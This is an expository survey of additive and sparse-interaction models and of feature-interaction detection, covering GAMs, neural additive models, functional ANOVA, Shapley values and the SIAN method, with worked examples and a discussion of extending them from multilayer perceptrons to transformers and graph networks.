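# Extending additive and sparse-interaction models from multilayer perceptrons to transformers and graph networks

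## Additive models, feature interactions and the three kinds of network

An additive model makes predictions by summing functions that each depend on only one input or a small group of inputs. For example, an additive model of credit risk might add a function of the applicant's income to a function of the length of their credit history. Plotting each of these functions as a curve shows how its input affects the prediction. Ordinary neural networks can't be read this way because they combine all their inputs. Researchers have built neural networks that keep the additive form, and others that also include the few most important interactions between inputs, but mainly for tabular data, where each column has a fixed meaning. For text, molecules and many images, they use two other kinds of network, transformers and graph networks, which combine inputs differently.

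### From straight lines to shape functions

Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced each weighted input with a smooth function of that input:

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = s_0 + s_1(x_1) + s_2(x_2) + \dots + s_p(x_p)$$

$y$ is the quantity to predict and $g$ is the link function, a fixed transformation of the output. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, the usual link is the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which lets the sum take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1. Each $s_j$ averages to zero over the data, so the constant $s_0$ equals the average of the whole sum. Later papers call the $s_j$ shape functions. Hastie and Tibshirani did not assume a form for these functions and estimated them one at a time with a smoother, which fits a curve to scattered points by averaging neighbouring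 points or fitting short lines to them.

A model is additive if its terms add up before the link, even if their effects don't add up in the probabilities that a user sees. Suppose a model starts at log-odds of −4 and each of two risk factors adds 2. The first factor raises the risk from 1.8% to 11.9%, and the second raises it from 11.9% to 50%. The second therefore appears to have almost four times the effect, although both add the same amount to the log-odds.

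A sum of single-input curves cannot represent interactions between inputs. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added terms $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ for selected pairs of inputs. Each pair term is a surface that a person can still inspect as a heatmap. On the datasets they tried, these models did almost as well as the best unrestricted ones. They suggest that this is because limited data are rarely enough to estimate a truly high-dimensional function, so the restriction removes more noise than signal. Because even 30 inputs have 435 possible pairs, Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, train only on a selected few.

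Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) brought the idea to neural networks in *Neural Additive Models*. They gave every input its own small network, trained the networks together and added up their outputs. One version of the small network has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. After training, they shifted each curve so that it averaged to zero over the training data, and moved the difference into a single constant. The plotted curves and the constant describe the model exactly, so a reader can compute its predictions from them.

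The accuracy results were mixed. In predicting death from intensive-care records, the neural additive model lost almost no accuracy, with an AUC (a ranking score on which 1 is perfect) of 0.830, against 0.832 for an unrestricted deep network and 0.791 for logistic regression. On California house prices, its typical error was 0.562, against 0.492 for the deep network and 0.728 for linear regression, so the additive form lost about 30% of the deep network's improvement over linear regression. Location is a likely reason. The curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, but adding a curve in longitude to a curve in latitude cannot raise predicted prices in one city without also raising them along a whole strip of the map.

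Agarwal and colleagues deliberately left out feature interactions and suggested that later work look for a small number of crucial ones. They also suggested applying the method to computer vision and language understanding.

### Feature interactions and their order

Loosely, two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, give "not good" and "not bad" as examples from film reviews. If "good" scores +1, "bad" −1 and "not" −2, adding the scores correctly makes "not good" negative, at −1, but it puts "not bad" at −3, when a reader would call it mild praise. With "good" and "bad" scored this way, no fixed score for "not" can make "not good" negative and "not bad" positive.

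The formal definition turns on what a sum can and cannot do. A function $f$ contains an interaction among a set $I$ of inputs if nobody can write it as a sum of functions that each leave out one member of $I$:

$$f(x) \neq \sum_{i \in I} f_i(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ means all the inputs except $x_i$. The number of inputs in $I$ is the order of the interaction. Formulas can mislead on this point. The function $\log(x_1^2 x_3) + x_2 x_3$, an example from Lou and colleagues, seems to tie $x_1$ to $x_3$, but the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the only interacting pair is $x_2$ and $x_3$.

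For two inputs that take the values 0 and 1 there is a simple test: compute $f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$. Any sum of single-input functions gives zero. Take the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_1x_2$$

whose four values are 6, 1, 2 and 0 in the order of the test. The result is 3, the coefficient of the product. The test needs all four combinations, and this was Ronald Fisher's argument in the 1920s for factorial experiments, which observe every combination of the factors instead of varying one at a time.

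### The functional ANOVA decomposition

The definition settles whether an interaction exists but not how big it is, because one function has many additive write-ups. In the example, $x_1$ could move out of its own term and into the pair term, making it $x_1 + 3x_1x_2$, and every prediction would stay the same. The functional ANOVA decomposition (from "analysis of variance") takes this freedom away. In the form that Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, set out, it splits a function of $d$ inputs into one term for each subset $S$ of them:

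$$f(x) = \sum_{S} f_S(x_S)$$

When the inputs are statistically independent, an explicit formula gives every term:

$$f_S(x_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid x_T]$$

The term for $S$ is the average of $f$ over all features outside $S$, minus the terms for the smaller subsets of $S$. Each term except the constant averages to zero, no two terms are correlated, and the variances of the terms add up to the variance of $f$.

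The example is small enough to do in full. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent fair coin flips, worth 0 or 1.

- The constant is the mean of the four values, $(0 + 1 + 2 + 6)/4 = 2.25$.
- Averaging over $x_2$ with $x_1$ held fixed gives $2.5x_1 + 1$. Subtracting the constant leaves the effect of $x_1$, which is $2.5(x_1 - \tfrac12)$.
- Averaging over $x_1$ gives $3.5x_2 + 0.5$, so the effect of $x_2$ is $3.5(x_2 - \tfrac12)$.
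- What remains is the pair effect, $3(x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12)$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Constant | Effect of $x_1$ | Effect of $x_2$ | Pair effect | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.25 | −1.25 | −1.75 | +0.75 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.25 | +1.25 | −1.75 | −0.75 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.25 | −1.25 | +1.75 | −0.75 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.25 | +1.25 | +1.75 | +0.75 | 6 |

The three effects have variances of 1.5625, 3.0625 and 0.5625, which sum to 5.1875, the variance of $f$. The interaction accounts for only about 11% of this variance, even though it has the largest coefficient in the original formula. Dropping the interaction leaves the best additive approximation, which is off by exactly 0.75 at all four points.

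The slope of $x_1$ is 2.5, although its coefficient in the formula for $f$ is 1. The extra 1.5 is the part of $3x_1x_2$ that $x_1$ predicts on its own when $x_2$ equals 1 half the time. If $x_2$ equalled 1 nine times in ten, the slope would be 3.7. A shape function therefore depends on both the model and the data distribution, so the same network can have different curves on data from two hospitals.

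With $d$ inputs, the decomposition has $2^d$ terms, which is more than a million for 20 inputs. It is useful when it is sparse, meaning that all but a few terms are negligible. Ferrere and colleagues found that first- and second-order terms often capture most of the variance in a model's output on their tabular datasets. This does not hold for every function. For three fair coin flips, the function $8(x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12)(x_3 - \tfrac12)$ has only a triple term, so a search limited to single inputs and pairs would find nothing. Search methods usually rule out such cases by assuming heredity, which means that a strong interaction comes with strong effects of its smaller subsets.

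### How the Shapley value divides an interaction

Many users want one number per input, so each interaction has to be divided among the inputs involved. The most common way to do this is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley's *A value for n-person games* (1953) showed that three axioms uniquely determine what each player in a cooperative game can expect from playing it. When the method is applied to a model, the players are the inputs, and the payoff of a set of inputs is the average output given their values, minus the overall average. An input's Shapley value is the mean change in the average output when that input is revealed, taken over all orders of revealing the inputs one at a time.

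At the point (1, 1) of the example there are two orders. If $x_1$ comes first, it moves the average from 2.25 to 3.5, a gain of 1.25. If it comes second, it moves the average from 4 to 6, a gain of 2. Its Shapley value is the mean, 1.625. The same steps give 2.125 for $x_2$, and the two add up to 3.75, the distance from the average output to the actual output of 6. Compared with the table, each input has received its own effect plus half of the pair effect of 0.75. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) works out the case of three independent inputs, in which the first one's share is

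$$f_1 + \tfrac12(f_{12} + f_{13}) + \tfrac13 f_{123}$$

and the pattern continues for larger sets. It also holds for variances. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, give each input its share of every variance component it belongs to, which in the example comes to 1.84375 for $x_1$ and 3.34375 for $x_2$.

The equal split is fair by the axioms, but it loses information about whether the inputs interact. A purely additive function with effects of 1.625 and 2.125 would produce the same two scores at (1, 1). The interaction can be detected only by comparing scores across points. When $x_2$ is 0, the Shapley value of $x_1 = 1$ drops to 0.875.

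### Dependent inputs

Everything so far assumed independent inputs, which are rare in real data. Owen and Prieur illustrate the problem with a linear function $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$ of two normally distributed inputs with correlation $\rho$. When both coefficients are 1 and the correlation is 0.5, the averaging procedure gives single-input effects of $1.5x_1$ and $1.5x_2$, then a "pair effect" of $-0.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$ to cancel the excess, even though the function has no interaction. The variances of the effects also no longer sum to the total variance, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) points out that the usual account of what a fitted additive model learns no longer holds either.

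The standard repair, which statisticians developed from the 1990s on, uses a weaker condition. Each term must be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its inputs, but two terms may correlate if neither's set of inputs contains the other's. Ferrere and colleagues assume that the inputs lie in a box where the probability density stays above a positive constant, which guarantees that the repaired decomposition exists and is unique. Owen and Prieur had objected that conditions of this kind exclude correlated normal variables and any distribution with holes, and that importance scores based on the repaired decomposition can be negative. They prefer the Shapley value of explained variance, which avoids both problems.

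Holes in the data can make it impossible to tell whether two features interact, however many samples there are. Suppose the data contain only the points (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Then $x_1x_2$ is always zero, so $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_1x_2$ and $x_1 + 2x_2$ agree at every point. In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) derive a decomposition for categorical inputs that still exists in such cases. It is no longer unique, and they favour the version with the simplest terms. Language has many such holes because most combinations of words never occur.

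### Multilayer perceptrons, transformers and graph networks

A multilayer perceptron takes a fixed list of numbers and passes it through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a nonlinear function, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The perceptron that Enouen and Liu use as a baseline for tabular data has hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Interactions arise because a unit adds several inputs *before* applying the nonlinear function. Three ReLU units are enough for the example above. The first takes $x_1$, the second takes $x_2$, and the third computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, which equals $x_1x_2$ when both inputs are zero or one. Output weights of 1, 2 and 3 then reproduce $f$ exactly. A neural additive model cannot include the third unit, because each of its small networks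 takes only one input.

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, usually with information about its position, and updates all the vectors through a stack of layers. For each token, the attention step computes a score for every token it can attend to, using a product of two learned vectors. The softmax function turns these scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1 by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a third token with a score of 2 changes the weights to 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47, even though the first two tokens have not changed. The attention step then computes a weighted sum of vectors from these tokens, and a residual connection adds the result to the token's existing vector. A small perceptron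 then processes each position separately, with its own residual connection, and the next layer repeats both steps.

A graph network takes a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Each node starts with a vector that describes it. In a round of message passing, each node adds or averages the messages from its neighbours, and a small network combines the result with the node's own vector to produce a new one. After one round a node's vector depends on its immediate neighbours, and after three rounds on everything within three steps. To predict a property of the whole graph, the network typically sums or averages the node vectors and applies a final perceptron. For an additive model, graphs differ from tables in that the number of inputs varies from one example to the next and an edge can matter as much as a node.

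### Symmetry

*Geometric Deep Learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2021) uses one principle to describe networks for sets, grids, graphs and curved surfaces, which is that they respect the symmetries of their data. A symmetry is a change to the input that leaves its meaning the same. Renumbering the atoms of a molecule does not change the molecule, so its predicted energy should be invariant, meaning that it stays the same. If the network predicts something for every atom, those outputs should be renumbered along with the atoms, and the network is then equivariant. The same reasoning applies to rotating a molecule or shifting a picture by a few pixels. A transformer without position information is equivariant to reordering its tokens, and in that respect it resembles a graph network in which every node neighbours every other.

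Symmetry restricts additive models in a way that tabular data does not. If a model $f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$ must give the same answer when its two inputs are swapped, then $f_1$ and $f_2$ can differ only by a constant, and the model reduces to one shared function applied to every input. In a table, income and age can each have their own curve because the columns are not interchangeable. The nodes of a graph have no fixed order, so a symmetric additive model needs either one curve per *kind* of node or one function that takes the node's description as input. Pairs must likewise share a function that ignores the order of its two arguments.

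### Additive by design, or fitted afterwards

One way to get an additive description of a neural network's predictions is to build a network that is additive by design, as Agarwal and colleagues did. The other is to train whatever network works best and then fit a surrogate, a simple model that imitates its outputs. LIME, for instance, fits a linear model to a network's behaviour around a single data point. Many such methods get their data by masking, which means removing inputs and recording how the output changes. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) distinguish self-interpretable networks, which produce an explanation along with the prediction, from post-hoc methods, which add a separate explainer to a trained network. They object that post-hoc methods often need a lot of computation and do not easily capture how the network actually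 processes its inputs.

In the running example, an additive surrogate fitted to $f$ by least squares is $-0.75 + 2.5x_1 + 3.5x_2$, which is off by 0.75 everywhere. An additive network trained directly on the same four values would learn the same two curves and make the same errors, because neither model can represent the interaction. With the surrogate, $f$ still makes the predictions, so they are right but the explanation is off by 0.75. With the additive network, the explanation is exact but the predictions are off by 0.75. Which error is worse depends on the use. A doctor who must justify a decision may prefer an exact account of a slightly worse model, but someone auditing a large language model that is already in service can only use a surrogate.

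Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that an additive model is interpretable only if its inputs are. A reader can learn something from an exact curve for income or blood pressure, but would learn little from an equally exact curve for the brightness of one pixel.

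## Selecting a few interactions in a multilayer perceptron

A neural additive model with one curve per input cannot represent interactions, but a model with a term for every set of inputs would be too large to train or read. Thirty inputs form 174,436 sets of up to five. Enouen and Liu first train an ordinary multilayer perceptron and measure which inputs it combines. They then train a Sparse Interaction Additive Network (SIAN), a second network with terms for those sets only. The perceptron helps choose the terms but is not used for the final predictions, so a SIAN is additive by design.

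### Earlier ways to find or limit interactions

The University of Southern California research group that developed SIAN had already found a way to detect interactions from a perceptron's weights. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) introduces this method, neural interaction detection, which relies on the fact that inputs can interact only if they feed a common hidden unit. For each unit in the first hidden layer, the method multiplies the smallest absolute weight among the inputs in a set by the unit's influence on the output, which it estimates from the weights of the later layers. The set's score is the sum of these products over all units. In the three-unit network for $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_1x_2$, only the third unit receives both inputs. Its incoming weights are 1 and 1 and its output weight is 3, so the pair scores 3.

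To avoid checking every set of inputs, the method considers only the two inputs with the largest weights at each unit, then the three largest, and so on. On ten synthetic functions, it separated true pairs from false ones with an average AUC of 0.92. Additive Groves, a much slower method that fits tree models with and without each interaction, reached 0.87. Tsang and colleagues then rebuilt the model as a sum of small networks, adding the top-ranked interactions until the sum predicted as well as the original. On California house prices, adding two interactions closed 99% of the gap between the sum and the original model. The first was longitude with latitude, whose joint effect single-input curves cannot represent. On a letter-recognition dataset, the method found one interaction among all 16 inputs, so the sum was no simpler than the perceptron. The method also tends to report three linked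 pairs, as in $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3$, as one three-way interaction. It also requires each first-layer weight to belong to one input, whereas a transformer applies the same weights to every token.

In 2018, Tsang, Liu and colleagues, in *Neural Interaction Transparency (NIT)*, tried to limit the mixing during training. They had trained perceptrons on $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ and found that the first hidden layer could keep the two products apart, but that nearly all the relevant units in the second layer mixed all four inputs. Their own network splits into 20 separate blocks after the first layer, and they add a penalty to the training objective:

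$$\max\{\max_i \hat{k}_i - K,\ 0\} + \lambda \frac{1}{\tilde{B}} \sum_i \hat{k}_i$$

Here $\hat{k}_i$ is the number of inputs that block $i$ uses, $K$ is the highest order allowed and $\tilde{B}$ is the number of blocks in use. The first part is zero as long as no block exceeds $K$, and the second favours small blocks. On bike rentals, the error fell from 0.31 with pairs to 0.24 at order four, compared with 0.22 for an unrestricted perceptron. The experiments also included photographs of cats and deer, with 3,072 pixel values as inputs. At order 20 the blocks matched the perceptron's AUC of 0.860, although 20 blocks of 20 inputs can use at most 400 of the pixel values. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because a perceptron is a weak image classifier and a function of 20 pixel values cannot be plotted.

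Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021), in *NODE-GAM*, object that NIT needs two stages of training and does not make its pair terms unique. Their model is a network of differentiable decision trees. Each tree starts by splitting on a weighted mixture of all inputs, and during training the weights sharpen until the tree uses only one input, or two in the pair version. Trees can pass results to each other only if they use the same inputs. After training, a step called purification makes the pair terms unique by moving whatever it can from them into the single curves. On bike rentals, adding pairs cut the error from 100.7 to 49.8, compared with 36.2 for the unrestricted trees. Training selects the pairs, so the model needs no separate detection step. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) also builds selection into training, for models made of small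 perceptrons. NODE-GAM stops at pairs, while SIAN's contribution is a search that can go to triples and larger interactions.

### Scoring a set of inputs with Archipelago

The search needs a score for how strongly a given set of inputs interacts inside the trained perceptron. Enouen and Liu take theirs from Archipelago, a method that Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, developed to explain single predictions. It compares a data point $x^\star$ with a neutral baseline $x'$. An input is "on" when it has its value from $x^\star$ and "off" when it has its value from $x'$. For inputs $i$ and $j$, with all other inputs held at some context $x$, the score is

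$$\omega_{ij}(x) = \left( \frac{f(x^\star_i, x^\star_j, x) - f(x'_i, x^\star_j, x) - f(x^\star_i, x'_j, x) + f(x'_i, x'_j, x)}{h_i h_j} \right)^2$$

where $h_i$ is the distance between the on and off values of input $i$. The numerator is the four-value test for additivity, so for $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_1x_2$, with 1 as on and 0 as off, the score is $3^2 = 9$.

With more than two inputs, a pair's score can depend on which of the other inputs are on. A full average would cover every on/off combination of those inputs, so Archipelago averages the scores from only two, one with all the other inputs on and one with all of them off. Since most of the model outputs are reused for several pairs, scoring every pair among $p$ inputs takes on the order of $p^2$ model calls. For larger sets of inputs, Enouen and Liu extend the alternating sum, which has eight terms for a triple.

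Archipelago takes large steps rather than computing exact derivatives. The numerator divided by $h_ih_j$ approximates the mixed second derivative, but a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its exact second derivative is zero wherever it exists and would miss every interaction. Archipelago also needs only the network's outputs, so it works on any model one can query.

### Growing the candidate sets

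The search relies on heredity to avoid scoring every set. Tsang and colleagues trace this idea to John Nelder, who argued in 1977 against treating an interaction separately from its variables. In the usual strong form, as *LIT-LVM* (2025) defines it for linear models, a pair can have a non-zero coefficient only if both of its inputs do. Enouen and Liu use a looser rule with two thresholds, $\theta$ for the strength of a set and $\tau$ for the share of its subsets that must already have passed:

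1. Score every single input, average its scores over the validation examples, and keep it if the average exceeds $\theta$.
2. For every set one size larger, find the share of its subsets with one input fewer that the search has kept. The set becomes a candidate if this share exceeds $\tau$.
3. Score the candidates, keep those above $\theta$, and return to step 2 until the sets reach the maximum order $K$.

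Enouen and Liu set $\tau$ to 0.5 and choose $\theta$ on validation data. The share must exceed 0.5, so a pair needs both of its inputs, a triple at least two of its three pairs, and a set of four at least three of its four triples.

Suppose the reference network has learned this function of four inputs:

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + 2x_2 + x_3 + 0.2x_4 + 3x_1x_2 + 2x_2x_3$$

Let every input be 1 when on and 0 when off, use one data point with all inputs on, and set $\theta$ to 1. The search then scores these sets:

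| Set | Difference, others on | Difference, others off | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 5 | 2 | 14.5 | keep |
| {2} | 7 | 2 | 26.5 | keep |
| {3} | 3 | 1 | 5 | keep |
| {4} | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | drop |
| {1, 2} | 3 | 3 | 9 | keep |
| {1, 3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | drop |
| {2, 3} | 2 | 2 | 4 | keep |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | drop |

The search never scores a pair that contains $x_4$, because $x_4$ failed when scored alone. The triple {1, 2, 3} becomes a candidate because two of its three pairs passed, but its alternating sum is zero. No other triple has enough passing pairs, so the search stops after scoring 8 of the 15 possible sets. The final model has a constant, three curves and two heatmaps. It omits the small effect of $x_4$, so if $x_4$ is a fair coin flip, every prediction is off by 0.1.

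Heredity is a milder assumption here than for effects in the functional ANOVA decomposition. The function $8(x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12)(x_3 - \tfrac12)$ has only a triple effect when the inputs are fair coins, but switching $x_1$ on changes its output by 2 whether the other two inputs are both on or both off. Each single input therefore scores 4 and each pair 16, so the search reaches the triple. Enouen and Liu prove a general version for two-valued inputs. If the score averages over all contexts, it equals the sum of the squared coefficients of every term that contains the set, so the search finds all true interactions and all their subsets.

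The proof does not cover the two-context shortcut. For example, if the function is $x_1x_2(1 - x_3)$ and every input is again on at the data point, changing $x_1$ has no effect when the other two inputs are both on or both off, so the search would drop $x_1$. Averaging over many validation examples makes such misses less likely but does not rule them out. *Sparse Deep Additive Model with Interactions* (2025) does not rely on heredity. It first looks for inputs whose interactions can be detected in their individual behaviour, then tests pairs among those inputs only. It can still miss interactions whose effects on individual behaviour cancel through symmetry, which the paper considers rare.

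### Results on seven datasets

After the search, Enouen and Liu train one small perceptron for each chosen set, with hidden layers of 16, 12 and 8 units, and add up the outputs. Running these networks one after another would be slow, so Enouen and Liu combine them into one large network in which the weights between different sets are zero. For a model with all pairs on the bike data, this cut training from 160 minutes to about 5.

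The seven datasets have between 8 and 90 inputs and between 6,497 and 11 million rows. The table gives the AUC (higher is better) for deaths in intensive care (the MIMIC-III records) and Higgs boson detection, and the mean squared error (lower is better) for the other five.

| Dataset | Inputs | SIAN, order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 5 | Full perceptron | NODE-GAM, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
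| MIMIC-III | 30 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.844 | 0.826 |
| Higgs boson | 28 | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.798 | 0.802 | 0.823 | 0.811 |
| Appliance energy | 30 | 0.718 | 0.763 | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.945 | 1.064 |
| Bike rentals | 13 | 0.387 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.149 | 0.374 | 0.111 |
| California housing | 8 | 0.378 | 0.302 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.283 | 0.222 |
| Wine quality | 12 | 0.551 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 | 0.521 |
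| Song year | 90 | 0.860 | 0.842 | 0.831 | 0.821 | 0.791 | 0.806 |

SIAN does better than the full perceptron on five of the seven datasets. On MIMIC-III, single curves alone beat the perceptron by 0.004, and pairs add another 0.007. On appliance energy, each added interaction order, up to three, makes the predictions worse. In these cases the restriction seems to help mainly by preventing overfitting.

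The full perceptron beats SIAN on Higgs and song year, the two largest datasets. Enouen and Liu conclude that these datasets must contain important interactions among more than five inputs. They may be right, but NODE-GAM also beats the order-five SIAN on both datasets, and it uses no interactions larger than pairs. At least part of SIAN's deficit must therefore come from how well its small networks fit each term.

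The method works best on the bike rental data, where two functions explain 84% of the variance. One is a heatmap of hour against working day, with peaks at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. on working days and steady afternoon demand on other days. The other is a curve for temperature. The comparison with the full perceptron is less convincing because its error of 0.374 is high for this dataset. The perceptron in the NIT experiments had a root mean squared error of 0.22, or about 0.05 when squared, though the figures are comparable only if both papers scaled the counts alike. If they did, even a poorly fitted reference network was good enough to pick out the right pair.

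On MIMIC-III the pair model needs 45 functions, which fit on a few pages. A hospital might want to read them to find patterns that would be misleading if taken as causal. In one function, the risk of death falls as patients score higher on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures alertness, but rises again between 13 and the top scores of 14 and 15. Enouen and Liu think this is probably because patients with lower scores receive special care, so the curve doesn't show that full alertness is dangerous.

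SIAN's curves are smooth, which is a disadvantage when house prices jump from one block to the next. Enouen and Liu therefore extended NODE-GAM to triples of features, which they chose with their own search. The error fell from 0.222 to 0.175 on the housing data, but only from 0.521 to 0.496 on the wine data. The search thus also worked with a different kind of model, though still on tabular data.

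### What the method takes for granted

SIAN depends on several properties of tables, the most basic being that each column means the same thing in every row. The "hour" column always holds the hour, so it makes sense to average the score of a set of features over many examples and then fit one function of those features for the whole dataset.

The number of columns must also be small. Ninety inputs form 4,005 pairs, but a text of 200 tokens has 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples. Heredity reduces the number of sets to score only if many inputs or pairs fail the threshold.

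Each input also needs an "off" value. Enouen and Liu use zero, which is harmless in a column scaled to average zero but unrealistic for raw blood pressure, since no living patient has a reading of zero. Switching inputs separately can also create impossible examples. Combining the latitude of Los Angeles with the longitude of San Francisco gives a point in the Pacific Ocean, and the price the network predicts there is included in the score. *InstaSHAP* trains an additive model on masked inputs.

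The search will stop too early unless heredity holds at least roughly. Researchers have since found a similar nesting of interactions in large language models, but heredity may not hold for a new dataset.

The method depends on low-order interactions being enough. Enouen and Liu argue that the data needed to estimate a term grow exponentially with its order. With ten bins per input, a pair of inputs has 100 cells and a set of five has 100,000, nearly five times the number of rows in the housing data. They also show that, for a general class of smooth random functions, the total strength of the interactions eventually shrinks as their order rises. But the letter-recognition data have a 16-way interaction, so the order can be high even in a small table.

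Finally, a person must be able to look at each fitted function. A function of one input is easy to draw as a curve, and a function of two as a heatmap. Three inputs are harder to show. For latitude, longitude and population in the housing data, Enouen and Liu had to show separate maps for low and high population in three regions. An additive model can include a term with five inputs, but that term is itself a black box. *LIT-LVM* describes pairs as the usual "sweet spot" between flexibility and interpretability.

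Even the graphs that a person can draw are less reliable when inputs are correlated. In an example from Enouen and Liu, the function is $x_1x_2$ and the two inputs are always equal, so the pair term becomes $-x_1x_2$, the opposite of the true interaction. They expect the problem to be serious for neighbouring pixels and for words that often occur together.

### Detection works on other networks, but rebuilding does not follow

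Enouen and Liu write that "a primary limitation of the current work is its focus on multilayer perceptrons". They note that transformers and geometric deep learning, which includes graph networks, achieve the best results in many fields, and they call extending their work to such architectures a key direction. The limitation affects the two halves of their method differently.

Because Archipelago detects interactions by treating the model as a black box, Tsang and colleagues could apply it to BERT, a transformer they had trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and to ResNet152, a convolutional network for images. For text, they switched a word off by replacing it with an underscore. For images, they grouped the pixels into segments and blacked these out. To rate a group of words or segments, they switched on only that group and measured how far the output moved from the baseline.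 The text ratings correlated at 0.836 with human sentiment labels for phrases, against 0.794 for the next best method. The image ratings identified segments belonging to the predicted class with an AUC of 0.919, against 0.786 for the next best method. Both comparisons use only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's ratings, though the text results were similar at other cut-offs.

However, these numbers measure how well Archipelago rates a given group, while SIAN uses its detector. Tsang and colleagues tested the detector on four synthetic functions of 40 inputs, and it ranked the interacting pairs perfectly. Competing methods did little better than chance on three of the four, but those three contained interactions designed for the two contexts that Archipelago examines. The true interactions in BERT and ResNet152 are unknown, so Tsang and colleagues could only check that additional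 random contexts hardly changed the list of top pairs, which shows that the list is stable but not necessarily correct. *H-Sets* (2026) still uses Archipelago as a comparison method for images.

A transformer can replace SIAN's reference perceptron, as long as the data are a table. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) start with TabPFN, a transformer trained on synthetic tables. They detect its interactions by masking columns, keep the sets that turn up most often across the rows, and give them to an additive model made of decision trees. They compared nine ways of choosing interactions on 79 small datasets. On the regression tasks, their method had an average rank of 3.52, against 4.64 for the standard greedy search for pairs. In a separate comparison of six models, TabPFN predicted better than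 the additive model, with an average rank of 1.63 against 2.26.

Jia and colleagues could rebuild the model as a sum because a pair of columns, such as 2 and 5, meant the same thing in every row. In text, the third and seventh words might be "not" and "good" in one film review and "the" and "of" in the next. We would learn little about any particular words by averaging the scores of these two positions over many reviews, and a function fitted to the positions would have to cover every pair of words in the language. The atoms of a molecule have no fixed order, so there are no consistent positions to average over. Archipelago can still find that "not" and "good" interact in one review, but this does not give a term that predicts the sentiment of the next one.

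## Tokens, image patches and nodes as features, and how to remove one

Text, images and graphs have no columns, so researchers have to decide what counts as one input before fitting an additive model. That decision determines how many interactions are possible and what it means to remove an input.

### What counts as one input

The simplest way to define a feature is by its position, but the seventeenth token, the top-left patch or node 5 rarely means the same thing in two examples. Adding one word to the start of a review moves every later word to the next position, where a different function scores it, even though the review's meaning barely changes. A corner patch keeps its meaning only if all the pictures are framed alike, as passport photos are.

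| Unit | What a shape function would be | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Position | A score for each word or patch that could appear there | Its meaning changes between examples |
| Vocabulary item | One score per word, wherever it appears | It ignores context and word order |
| Text segment | A function from a phrase or sentence to a score | Nearly every segment is new, so nobody can plot the function |
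| Concept | A curve over how strongly a concept is present | Another model has to detect the concept |
| Node attribute | A curve or score for a property such as the element | It ignores which nodes are joined |

A vocabulary item is the closest thing to a column, because "good" means roughly the same in most reviews. The additive model then gives each word a fixed score, so it cannot get both "not good" and "not bad" right. Pair terms would help, but a vocabulary of 30,000 words has about 450 million pairs. A word can also be too small a unit. To illustrate masking, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) removes "green" from "He is a green hand". A green hand is a novice, so neither "green" nor "hand" has its usual meaning there.

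Segments keep such phrases whole. *TabSHAP* (2026), a method for explaining language models that read table rows as text, masks the whole field because deleting the token "5" from "Age: 50" leaves "Age: 0", a different and impossible claim about the person. For ordinary prose, the function that scores a segment has to be a network itself, and researchers have built additive models of this kind. A reader can check each segment's score but cannot see the function as a curve.

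A concept such as "orange beak" could have a real curve, but the model that detects orange beaks would remain unexplained. Node attributes also give readable functions, but they miss the structure of the graph. Ethanol and dimethyl ether each have two carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. A model that adds up a score for each atom based only on its element must therefore predict the same boiling point for both, but ethanol boils at 78 °C and dimethyl ether at −24 °C.

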